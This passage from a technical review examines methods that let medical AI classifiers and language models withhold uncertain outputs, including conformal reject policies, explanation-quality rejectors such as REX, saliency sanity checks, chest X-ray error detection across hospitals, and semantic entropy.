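Löfström and colleagues tested how consistent the weights were on 25 datasets. When they explained the same model 30 times with the same calibration cases, the weights were practically identical. When they retrained the model on a new random sample each time, the weight of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.012 for one type of model and 0.015 for another, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 or 12 percentage points. The model's own probabilities varied by a similar amount, so the explanations were about as stable as the predictions. But in their real diabetes example, the most influential feature, glucose, had a weight of only 11 points, so a doctor could see a noticeably different explanation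 if the developers had trained on a different sample of patients.

### Reject policies and drift

The method is available as a Python package that can also act as a gate. The package builds a conformal prediction set for each case and accepts the case only if the set contains exactly one label. Calibrated Explanations' *Reject Policy Guide* offers three policies for handling the rest:

- FLAG produces an output for every case and marks the rejected ones.
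- ONLY_ACCEPTED produces outputs only for accepted cases.
- ONLY_REJECTED produces outputs only for rejected cases, for example to build a queue for human review.

Only ONLY_ACCEPTED withholds uncertain outputs. Under FLAG, the user still sees every prediction, and the developer has to decide what the mark should trigger.

The guide classifies a rejected case as "ambiguous" if its set contains several labels and "novel" if the set is empty. With only two labels and the package's default score, these names can be misleading. Suppose the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. The patient with a 60% probability of diabetes gets both labels and counts as ambiguous. If the model is accurate enough for the cut-off to be 70%, the same patient gets neither label and counts as novel, although nothing about them is unusual. An unusual input with a 95% probability for one label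 gets only that label and is accepted at either cut-off.

The package has an alternative score that takes the width of the Venn-Abers interval into account:

score = (1 − w) × interval width + w × default score

The guide recommends a w between 0.3 and 0.7. It also warns that if the gate accepts nothing, the package reports an estimated error rate of zero among accepted cases. A separate field shows that this isn't a real estimate, but someone who reads only the error rate could conclude that a useless gate works perfectly.

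The Calibrated Explanations page *Classification (Binary & Multiclass)* states that the calibration data must match the data the model receives in use, and gives no guarantee under drift, meaning a change in the data over time. As with conformal prediction, a new scanner or a different mix of patients could make both the probability and the intervals around the feature weights wrong without warning. The page also says that the feature intervals summarise the model's behaviour, not causal effects, so a weight of 30 points for glucose doesn't mean that lowering a patient's glucose would cut their risk of diabetes by 30 points.

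### Changes that would reduce uncertainty

*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) extends the method to look for changes that would narrow the interval, called "ensured" explanations. For the invented patient, changing glucose from 160 to 100 narrows the interval from 25 points to 11.

There can be many such changes. In a test on a dataset of wines with 11 measurements each, the method found an average of 15 alternative explanations per wine when it changed one feature at a time, and about 6 of them reduced the uncertainty. When it also combined changes to several features, it found 39 alternatives, of which 17 reduced the uncertainty. Löfström and colleagues therefore rank them with this formula:

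rank = (1 − w) × (1 − U) + w × P

U is the width of the new interval, P is the new probability of the label the model originally predicted, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. (A negative w favours changes that make the original label less likely.) With w at 0, the score depends only on the interval's width, so changing the patient's glucose to 100 scores higher (0.89) than changing the family history (0.83). With w at 0.5, the recommended setting, changing the family history scores higher (0.70 against 0.59) because it leaves diabetes as the more likely label.

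For one wine, the top-ranked changes included lowering the chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04, which made the predicted label more probable and more certain. But that prediction is for a different wine, and a narrower interval for a patient with lower glucose likewise doesn't make the prediction for the actual patient any more certain. Ensured explanations can help a doctor spot a value worth measuring again, or help a developer see which kinds of patient the calibration data lacks, but they don't show which additional test would settle the diagnosis. The experiments counted and ranked the explanations but didn't test whether they helped anyone make a decision.

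### Explanations from similar cases

Some designs compare a new input with past cases to make a prediction, explain it and measure its uncertainty. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this with an ordinary trained network. At every layer, the method finds the training cases whose internal values are closest to the new input's. These neighbours are the explanation, so a doctor could compare a new X-ray with similar old ones.

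The method then counts the neighbours whose label differs from the prediction. The prediction's credibility is the share of calibration cases with at least as many mismatches. Suppose the method finds 100 neighbours across all the layers for a prediction of "pneumonia", and 10 of them have a different label. If 60% of the calibration cases had 10 or more mismatches, the credibility is 60%. If there are 45 mismatches and only 3% of the calibration cases had at least that many, the credibility is 3% and a gate can withhold the output.

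Using every layer helps catch images that someone has subtly altered to fool the network. An altered picture of a panda may still have panda neighbours in the early layers but school buses in the later ones. The average credibility was below 10% on images that Papernot and McDaniel had rotated or otherwise transformed, and on images from classes outside the training data. An ordinary network's confidence on these images was 20–50%.

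Gutbrod and colleagues later tested a related score, a nearest-neighbour detector, which did only moderately well on near-OOD medical images. Credibility measures agreement between labels rather than distance, but agreement can also mislead. Li and colleagues' network for planes, cats and trucks barely distinguished dogs from cats, so a dog's neighbours would mostly be cats, and their agreement would make "cat" look credible.

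Prototype networks compare parts of an image with a fixed set of learned visual patterns, called prototypes. One of them, PIP-Net, divides an image into patches and measures how strongly each patch matches each prototype. It then keeps the strongest match for each prototype anywhere in the image and adds up the evidence for each label:

score for a label = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s is the strength of a match and w is the prototype's weight for that label. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, explains that the weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence. Most weights are zero. *Beyond L₂* (2026) points out that the prototypes with non-zero weights therefore account for a label's exact score. This makes the explanation faithful to the model, unlike one that only approximates its behaviour.

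With this design, a gate can withhold an output when every label scores close to zero, because there is then no evidence for any of them. Suppose "pneumonia" has two prototypes with weights of 4 and 2. An X-ray that matches them with strengths of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 4.6, while an image that matches them with strengths of 0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.08.

However, PIP-Net can still find a match where there shouldn't be one. It applies a softmax to each patch, so the patch's match scores across all the prototypes add up to 1. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains that the aim is for each patch to match at most one prototype. But if an unfamiliar patch resembles one prototype slightly more than the rest, the softmax may turn that small difference into a strong match.

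The explanations can also be hard to understand. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning. If one prototype matches both the edge of a rib and a medical tube, for example, a radiologist can't tell whether a match supports the diagnosis.

### Explaining why the gate withheld an output

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) explains the gate's decision instead of the model's prediction. The method generates many slightly altered versions of a rejected case and records which ones the gate also rejects. It then trains a small decision tree to reproduce those decisions. The explanation is either a list of the features that matter most to the tree or a counterfactual, meaning a small change that would lead the tree to accept the case.

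To test whether these explanations identified the real cause of a rejection, Artelt and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the features in four datasets. For the cases that the gate rejected because of the noise, they measured how many of the noisy features each explanation included. Across three types of classifier, the lists of important features included between 18% and 58% of the noisy features on average, and the counterfactuals between 4% and 50%. Counterfactuals did worse partly because they usually change only one feature. In the worst case, the tree rejected only 40% of the cases that the gate had rejected, so its explanation often described a decision that the gate hadn't made.

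The study didn't test whether people find the explanations useful, which probably depends on whether they can act on them. If the explanation is that the gate would have accepted a scan with better contrast, the hospital can repeat the scan, but it can't do anything if the explanation is that the patient is too young.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose a method called egRUE that divides the uncertainty itself among the features. It uses a network that compresses the input before making a prediction, and adds a decoder that tries to rebuild the original input from the compressed version. The decoder learns from the same training data as the model, so it should do worse on unfamiliar inputs. For each feature, egRUE multiplies the rebuilding error by the feature's share of importance in the prediction:

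uncertainty = (error₁ × importance₁) + (error₂ × importance₂) + …

Each feature's contribution is its reconstruction error multiplied by its importance. If the decoder reconstructs two features with an error of 0.5 each, one with 60% of the importance contributes 0.30 and one with 10% contributes 0.05. Wang and colleagues calculate importance from how sensitive the prediction is to each feature and how far the patient's value is from those of training cases.

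One example is a 71-year-old man whom the model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. The prediction's total uncertainty was 0.916, and the feature "smoker" contributed 0.48 of it. An oncologist who saw this said that a yes-or-no answer wasn't enough and that the model needed data on how much the man smoked. Unlike an ensured explanation, this breakdown of the uncertainty pointed to information that a doctor could obtain about the actual patient.

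In tests on retinal scans, blood cells and two cancer datasets, egRUE ranked errors at least as well as the other methods, but the difference was sometimes small. Its failure-detection AUROC was 0.835 for lung cancer and 0.812 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.814 and 0.812 for entropy, which needs no decoder. egRUE was much better than the other methods at detecting unfamiliar retinal scans. On scans from another dataset, its AUROC was 0.961 for diseases that were in the training data, compared with 0.742 for the best alternative. For new diseases, egRUE's AUROC was 0.977.

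Since egRUE did almost equally well on both kinds of scan, it was probably responding mainly to differences in how the two datasets' images looked. This complicates the error-detection result for retinal scans, because 618 of the 1,618 test images came from the other dataset. If the model made more errors on those images, egRUE could rank errors well just by detecting which dataset an image came from. Wang and colleagues prove that the uncertainty sets upper and lower limits on the prediction error, but the proof assumes a network with linear, invertible layers, which real image classifiers don't have.

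### The egRUE user study

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations on five medical experts, who each answered nine questions about images of blood cells. The model's prediction was correct with low uncertainty in three questions, wrong with high uncertainty in another three, and wrong with low uncertainty in the last three.

For each question, the experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw egRUE's explanation, which highlighted the parts of the cell that contributed most to the uncertainty. The researchers asked the experts whether the explanation had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction, and why.

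Before the experts saw the explanations, 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions agreed with the model. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent people from relying too much on a model. But half of those 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty, where the score suggested the model was right, so the combined figure doesn't show how often the experts ignored a warning.

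The explanations tended to raise experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. When the prediction was wrong but the uncertainty was low, the effect was mixed, and in 4 of the 15 responses the expert became more confident in the wrong answer. All four said this was because the explanation highlighted the same things they had been unsure about. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the explanations matched expert reasoning, but these experts treated agreement about what was uncertain as a reason to trust the prediction.

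A gate would have withheld the wrong predictions that had high uncertainty even without the explanations, and the explanations did not reliably protect against silent failures, which are wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The study had five experts, nine images and no comparison group, so it can't reliably estimate the size of any of these effects.

### Explanations built from unfamiliar inputs

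LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, can produce misleading explanations even when the patient's data is ordinary. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The explanation depends on how LIME alters the copies, and repeated runs on the same case can give different explanations.

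SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. It calculates how much the model's average output changes when a feature becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 20% when nothing about the patient is known, 45% with glucose alone, 30% with age alone and 60% with both. Glucose adds 25 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after age, so its value is 27.5 points. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after glucose, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to 40 points, the whole difference between 20% and 60%.

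To estimate the average risk when only age is known, SHAP has to fill in the other features. It commonly treats the features as independent and takes the missing values from other patients. A 19-year-old could then get a 45-year-old's number of pregnancies. The training data may include no such patient, so the model's output for that combination means little, but SHAP still includes it in the average. An input can therefore pass an out-of-distribution check while its explanation relies on altered inputs that would fail the same check.

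Calibrated Explanations makes far fewer changes and takes its new values from real calibration cases. But changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can still produce a combination of values that no real patient could have.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose discarding the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training data for the case. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, the case is ambiguous and the user gets a counterfactual, because a similar case with a different label is probably close by. If both are low, the user gets SHAP values, which should be more stable.

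Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas on ten small datasets by measuring how much the SHAP values changed when they slightly altered the input. SHAP values were usually less stable for ambiguous cases. With one way of measuring uncertainty, the rank correlation between ambiguity and instability ranged from −0.31 to 0.68 across the datasets. After they removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation rose in eight datasets and stayed the same in two. The largest rise was from −0.31 to 0.52. But when they measured uncertainty with an ensemble, removing the most uncertain 30% lowered the correlation in five of the ten datasets.

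These correlations don't show that the discarded explanations were worse than the ones that remained. Zhu and colleagues support that claim with two examples, an outlying glass sample and an unusual handwritten digit, and they didn't measure whether discarding explanations prevented any errors. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more direct support, reporting strong correlations between epistemic uncertainty and both the stability of explanations and their faithfulness to the model. Its method sets how much computation to use for each explanation based on that uncertainty.

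Under this proposal, the user still receives the prediction after the system discards its explanation. But if the model has too little data to support an explanation, the prediction is doubtful for the same reason, and a gate based on epistemic uncertainty would withhold both. Checking the explanation separately would then help only when the uncertainty is low but the explanation is still poor. Gates trained on people's ratings of explanations are meant to catch such cases.

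## Withholding a prediction because its explanation is poor

A prediction based on a shortcut, such as the mark that a portable machine leaves on an X-ray, can pass both a confidence check and an out-of-distribution check. The system could still withhold the prediction if an explanation gives most of the weight to the mark.

The benefit of withholding these outputs depends on whether the shortcut still works, so much of it is protection against a later change. Suppose the model relies on the mark for 100 of the 1,000 invented X-rays, and the mark leads to the right answer for 95 of them. A gate that finds all 100 withholds 95 correct outputs to prevent 5 errors, which is worthwhile under Chow's rule only if d, the penalty for withholding an output, is below 0.05. If the hospital then starts using the portable machine for healthier patients too, and the model gets 50 of the 100 wrong, the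 same gate is worthwhile at any d below 0.5.

### Learning to reject low-quality explanations

Stradiotti and colleagues call this approach learning to reject low-quality explanations, or LtX. An LtX model consists of a predictor f, an explainer e that gives each feature a relevance score, and a rejector that gives the explanation a quality score φ. For an input x, the user receives:

- nothing, if φ(x, f, e) < τ
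- the prediction f(x) and its explanation e(f, x), otherwise

The threshold τ can be set to withhold as many outputs as people have time to review, or a share of outputs equal to the share of poor explanations in the training data.

Their rejector, REX, is a small classifier trained on explanations labelled as good or poor. It receives the relevance scores and two measurements that need no human judgement:

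- Faithfulness measures whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour. Changing the features marked as irrelevant should barely affect the prediction, and changing the relevant ones should affect it a lot.
- Stability measures whether the explainer gives similar scores when it runs again on the same case. Stradiotti and colleagues ran it ten times and averaged the correlations.

A good explanation must also be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a person. In the main tests, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. The least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% automatically counted as poor.

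The researchers simulated the plausibility labels. For each dataset, they listed features that should or shouldn't matter, and they counted an explanation as plausible if it treated more than half of the listed features correctly. In data about people's incomes, for example, sex, race and native country shouldn't matter. For two medical datasets, they based the lists on clinical guidelines and research.

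The AUROC here is the probability that a good explanation scores higher than a poor one. The alternatives to REX were the model's confidence, the novelty of the input, the novelty of the explanation and an existing measure trained on human ratings.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | REX | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic breast cancer records | Whether a patient needs surgery | 0.67 | 0.62 |
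| Brain recordings | Whether a person is asleep | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Celebrity faces | Gender | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Census records | Income | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Criminal records | Reoffending | 0.99 | 0.75 |

On the sleep data, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.24, so its more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. Withholding the least confident predictions would have removed many of the best-explained ones first.

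The high scores in the table don't show that REX can predict an expert's opinion, because fixed rules produced all three labels from numbers that REX also received. An AUROC of 0.99 shows only that REX can learn such a rule from examples.

A test with real people was harder. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that a shot in a football match becomes a goal, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations from people who watched and played football. They removed careless raters and explanations whose ratings varied widely, which left 718 explanations. REX scored 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 0.46 for confidence. They did not run a similar test with doctors.

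REX also predicts how good an explanation is, not whether the prediction is right. On the breast cancer data, the underlying model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two labels) of 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. So an output could pass REX with an excellent explanation and still easily be wrong. Stradiotti and colleagues say that REX doesn't optimize predictive performance and suggest combining it with an ordinary gate.

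An explanation may also be poor because of the explainer. The researchers estimated SHAP values from 100 altered inputs per case, so some of the instability may have come from the sampling. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a method that identifies poor explanations from a fast explainer and improves them with more computation. If the extra computation fixes the explanation, there is no need to withhold the prediction.

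### Sanity checks of saliency maps

Some saliency maps depend very little on the model they are meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layer closest to the output, and checks whether the maps change. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can only memorize the images, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change in both tests.

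Grad-CAM, a common method that shows which regions of an image support a label, passed both tests, as did maps based on simple gradients. Two others, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps after the weights became random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had random weights. Someone judging the map by eye could therefore approve an explanation from a network that no longer worked.

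Sanity-check results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backprop passed a modified test in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, so a method that fails the original test may still be informative on other tasks.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A map that passes these tests may still fail to reveal a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created shortcuts using a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added the tag, for instance, to the hand X-rays of all the children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding that feature to other images changed the prediction to the associated label more than 85% of the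 time.

Saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the researchers knew what to look for and examined images that contained them, but they worked less well for the blur. When the researchers examined only images without the shortcut, as someone unaware of it might, none of the explanation methods reliably distinguished the faulty networks from normal ones. Saliency maps could also highlight a shortcut in an image even when the network didn't rely on it.

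In a study with 200 participants, people who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts couldn't use any of the explanations to spot a faulty dog-breed classifier. Among those who had been told, the study found evidence of a benefit only from concept explanations, and only when the shortcut was visible.

However, people may miss information that software can use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations contain significant information about whether a model relies on a shortcut, even one nobody knows about in advance. A trained rejector might be able to use this information, but the REX tests don't establish this because the researchers had listed the suspicious features beforehand.

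### Chest X-ray errors at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether explanations can identify individual errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

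They tested both on 25,554 X-rays: 21,834 from NIH patients left out of training, 720 from Stanford Hospital in the CheXpert dataset, and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi in the VinDr-CXR dataset. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

A model flagged a finding if it gave that finding a probability above a threshold chosen on NIH data. Depending on the model and site, between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues asked whether the explanations for wrong flags differed from those for correct ones.

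They summarized each explanation by its anatomical enrichment, E:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) ÷ (share of the image that the region covers)

The chest region contains the lungs, the heart and a small margin around them. If this region covers 60% of an image and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

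Before the analysis, the researchers specified three hypotheses:

- H1: for the same finding, explanations are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- H2: wrong flags have less concentrated explanations than correct flags.
- H3: adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

DenseNet's results supported H1 when each finding was analysed separately. Its Grad-CAM maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others, so H1 failed for the transformer.

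For H2 and H3, the researchers measured the failure-detection AUROC among flagged findings. They used the margin, which is how far the model's output was above the threshold, as the confidence score. For H3, they fitted two error detectors on half of the NIH test patients. Both used the margin and the agreement between the model's predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image, and one also used enrichment.

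| Model and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was clearly informative only for DenseNet in Hanoi, but it was worse than the margin there. Adding enrichment to the detector never helped much. The 95% confidence intervals excluded a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site, so H3 failed.

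Withholding flags whose explanations weren't concentrated on the chest would also have helped DenseNet very little. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, and the typical enrichment was similar for correct and wrong flags.

### Why the relationship reversed

For DenseNet, adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the relationship between enrichment and correctness reversed. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after adjustment for the other two scores, so the detector learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right.

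Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the model flagged and how often each was wrong. Maps for an enlarged heart, for example, had a median enrichment of about 1.94 at both NIH and Hanoi, higher than for most other findings. If enlarged-heart flags were mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, high enrichment would appear to predict errors at the first and correct answers at the second, even if it couldn't separate right flags from wrong ones for any single finding. When the researchers analysed each finding separately, DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was close to chance, at 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

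Refitting the detector with diagnoses from the new hospital corrected the direction but didn't clearly improve results for flagged findings. In Hanoi, the gain was 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

Refitting did help detect missed findings, where the model failed to flag a finding that was present. Adding enrichment raised the AUROC for these errors by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, probably because the model found some evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. The benefit depended on refitting with local diagnoses, since a detector fitted at NIH gained at most 0.008.

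Chapagai and colleagues argue that a hospital should instead use its diagnosed cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores. The thresholds chosen at NIH sometimes failed badly elsewhere. DenseNet's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it flagged only one of the 121 X-rays that showed edema and the transformer flagged none. DenseNet still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so it would have caught many more of them with a lower threshold.

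The study tested only a single, crude summary of an explanation. Enrichment can detect when a model relies on a tag in the corner of an image, but not when it relies on the wrong part of the lung. Grad-CAM often pointed to the wrong place. On a set of Stanford findings, the highest point of DenseNet's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by other radiologists. A check that used the expected location of each disease might detect more errors, but the researchers didn't test one.

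The NIH labels are another source of doubt. Software extracted them from radiology reports, so some flags counted as wrong may have been correct. The Stanford and Hanoi labels came from groups of radiologists. The study also didn't test how radiologists would use the maps, so it can't show whether they would notice errors that enrichment missed.

### Why a heatmap repeats the score

For a network like DenseNet, a heatmap is partly a different view of the confidence score. The network's final features form a grid of 10 by 10 positions, with 1,024 features at each. For a given finding, the class activation map multiplies the features at each position by the network's weights for that finding and adds the results:

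M(position) = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄

Here A₁ to A₁₀₂₄ are the features at that position. The finding's logit z is the average of the map plus a constant b:

z = b + average of M over all positions

On a grid with only four positions, a map with values of 6, 2, 0 and 0 would have an average of 2, and so would a map with 2 in every position. Both would give the same logit and therefore the same confidence. The map shows where the evidence is, but the score already reflects the total amount. For this type of network, Grad-CAM is the same map, rescaled and with its negative values removed.

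Among flagged findings, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin, so location contained separate information that could have helped to identify errors. But a confident false positive arises when the model finds strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a true positive. Chapagai and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP to test the transformer, which doesn't calculate its score in this way. Enrichment from these methods was close to useless for finding the transformer's wrong flags, so the link between the map and the score can't be the only reason for the failure.

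Explanations of how a model classified a photograph can be persuasive even when the classification is wrong. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Grad-CAM often highlighted a dog's whole face when the model had named the wrong breed, which made the prediction look convincing. Another method often highlighted the whole body or irrelevant areas. Its users rejected more predictions, so they did better when the model was wrong and worse when it was right. The poor maps made them more suspicious in general but didn't help them distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

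### Cases where explanations helped

Explanations have improved error detection in some language tasks. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained a model to answer questions by finding the answer in a passage, then tested it on three other collections of questions. For each answer, they used LIME or SHAP to estimate how much the model had relied on each word, and added up the estimates by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. A second model used these totals, the original model's probabilities and other features to predict whether the answer was right.

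In one collection, each passage had an added sentence designed to mislead the model. Ye and Durrett scored the quality of the shown answers from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores over all levels of coverage. The average was 70.9 using only the model's confidence, 77.4 using the second model without explanations, and 83.9 using the second model with LIME explanations. Explanations may make errors caused by a misleading sentence particularly easy to detect, because the model tends to rely on the wrong words. On the other two collections, adding LIME explanations improved the average by only 1.1 and 1.6 points.

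The second model had 500 labelled examples from each new collection. A hospital would need similar local data, and the chest X-ray study shows that even such data may not help. But Ye and Durrett used many details of each explanation instead of one summary, so a more detailed check might work better on images too.

A gate can also compare a prediction with an explanation produced separately. In *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (2020), one model predicts an image's class and another predicts a list of attributes. The gate withholds the output if the class and attributes don't fit together. With two fully independent models, accuracy rose from 92.3% on all cases to 98.1% on those the gate accepted. The gates in this experiment withheld at least 10% of the cases. Part of the increase may come from withholding difficult cases, as a confidence gate would.

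### Using explanations to detect a change in the data

Even if explanations can't identify individual errors, they may show that a model is working differently on new data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, developed a test for this, using tables of data:

1. Compute SHAP values for a set of familiar cases and for a batch of new ones.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of SHAP values apart.
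3. Measure its AUROC on cases it hasn't seen. A result near 0.5 means that the explanations look the same, and a higher one means that they have shifted.

Comparing explanations can be more useful than comparing the inputs directly, because the explanations stay the same when the only feature that changes is one the model doesn't use. The test can also detect a change in how features interact. In one simulation, two features became correlated, but each one's own distribution stayed the same. Their SHAP values clearly changed, although comparing the features one at a time showed no difference.

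The researchers also trained a model on data from California in 2014 to predict whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes. They then compared its explanations with those for people across the US in 2018. The explanations shifted least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the shift.

An explanation shift doesn't always mean that the model makes more errors. Suppose a model correctly predicts a quantity by adding two features, the first always between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In new data, the ranges swap. The first feature's SHAP values move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, so the test detects a large shift. But the quantity is still the sum of the two features, as in a similar example in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), so the model remains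 just as accurate.

After a concept shift, such as a new definition of a disease, a model's predictions and explanations stay the same, but more of the predictions are wrong. Mougan and colleagues say that their method can't detect such a shift or predict a fall in performance. The method also tests a whole batch of cases at once, so a hospital could use it to decide when to check a model, but not which patient's output to withhold.

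*GAIA* (2023) uses explanations to detect unfamiliar images one at a time. The method calculates how much a small change in each of the network's internal features would change the predicted label's logit. Many of these gradients are zero for a familiar image, because many features have no effect on the prediction, but far fewer are zero for an unfamiliar image, so the explanation spreads over many more features.

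One version of GAIA, called GAIA-Z, measures the share of non-zero gradients in each channel of the network, where a channel is one feature measured across the image. It combines the shares like this:

score = √(share₁² + share₂² + … + shareₖ²)

In a network with two channels, shares of 20% and 30% would give a score of 0.36, while shares of 80% and 90% would give 1.20. The gate withholds the output if the score is too high.

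With a network trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, GAIA accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 26.4% for the best existing method. On the larger photographs in ImageNet, a version of GAIA based on average gradients did worse than the best alternative, accepting 37.4% of unfamiliar images compared with 32.2%. GAIA does worse on vision transformers because existing attribution methods don't suit them well.

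All the unfamiliar images in these tests came from new classes, so the network was wrong about every one. In the chest X-ray study, by contrast, most wrong flags were for findings on the model's list, and the model had found convincing evidence for them in patients who didn't have them.

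## Language and vision-language models that answer or abstain

Most of the models described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Language models instead answer in free text, as do vision-language models, which take an image as well as a question. A doctor can ask a vision-language model what an X-ray shows without listing the possible diagnoses.

Free text complicates all three signals that a gate can use. Without a list of labels, the model assigns probabilities to pieces of text rather than to diagnoses. "Out of distribution" also loses much of its meaning, because the training data can include a large part of the public internet and hospitals usually can't inspect it. A disease may appear in thousands of training documents but no training images. The model generates any explanation the same way it generates the answer, so both can be wrong.

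### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁ to tₙ:

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Longer answers tend to have lower products, so a gate can use the average log probability per token instead.

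This score takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But it measures confidence in a wording rather than in a diagnosis. If a model gives "heart" a probability of 40%, "the heart" 35% and "cardiac silhouette" 15%, it puts 90% on one meaning, but no single answer gets more than 40%.

Some companies also hide the probabilities. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) therefore had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of the tests in *Knowing When to Abstain*.

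*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared nine confidence scores on five vision-language models and three collections of medical image questions. The average log probability had a failure-detection AUROC between 0.63 and 0.66. Four of the other scores came from probes, small networks that use the model's internal values to predict whether its answer is right. None of the nine scores reached 0.70 on any collection, but the probes had been trained only on everyday photographs.

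### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model can choose its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A gate can run the model several times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "heart" and "the heart" don't count as a disagreement, and computes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0.80 if seven of ten answers mean pneumonia, two mean heart failure and one means a normal X-ray, and zero if all ten mean pneumonia.

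Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and the gate needs a further step to decide which answers mean the same thing. Checking for agreement also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

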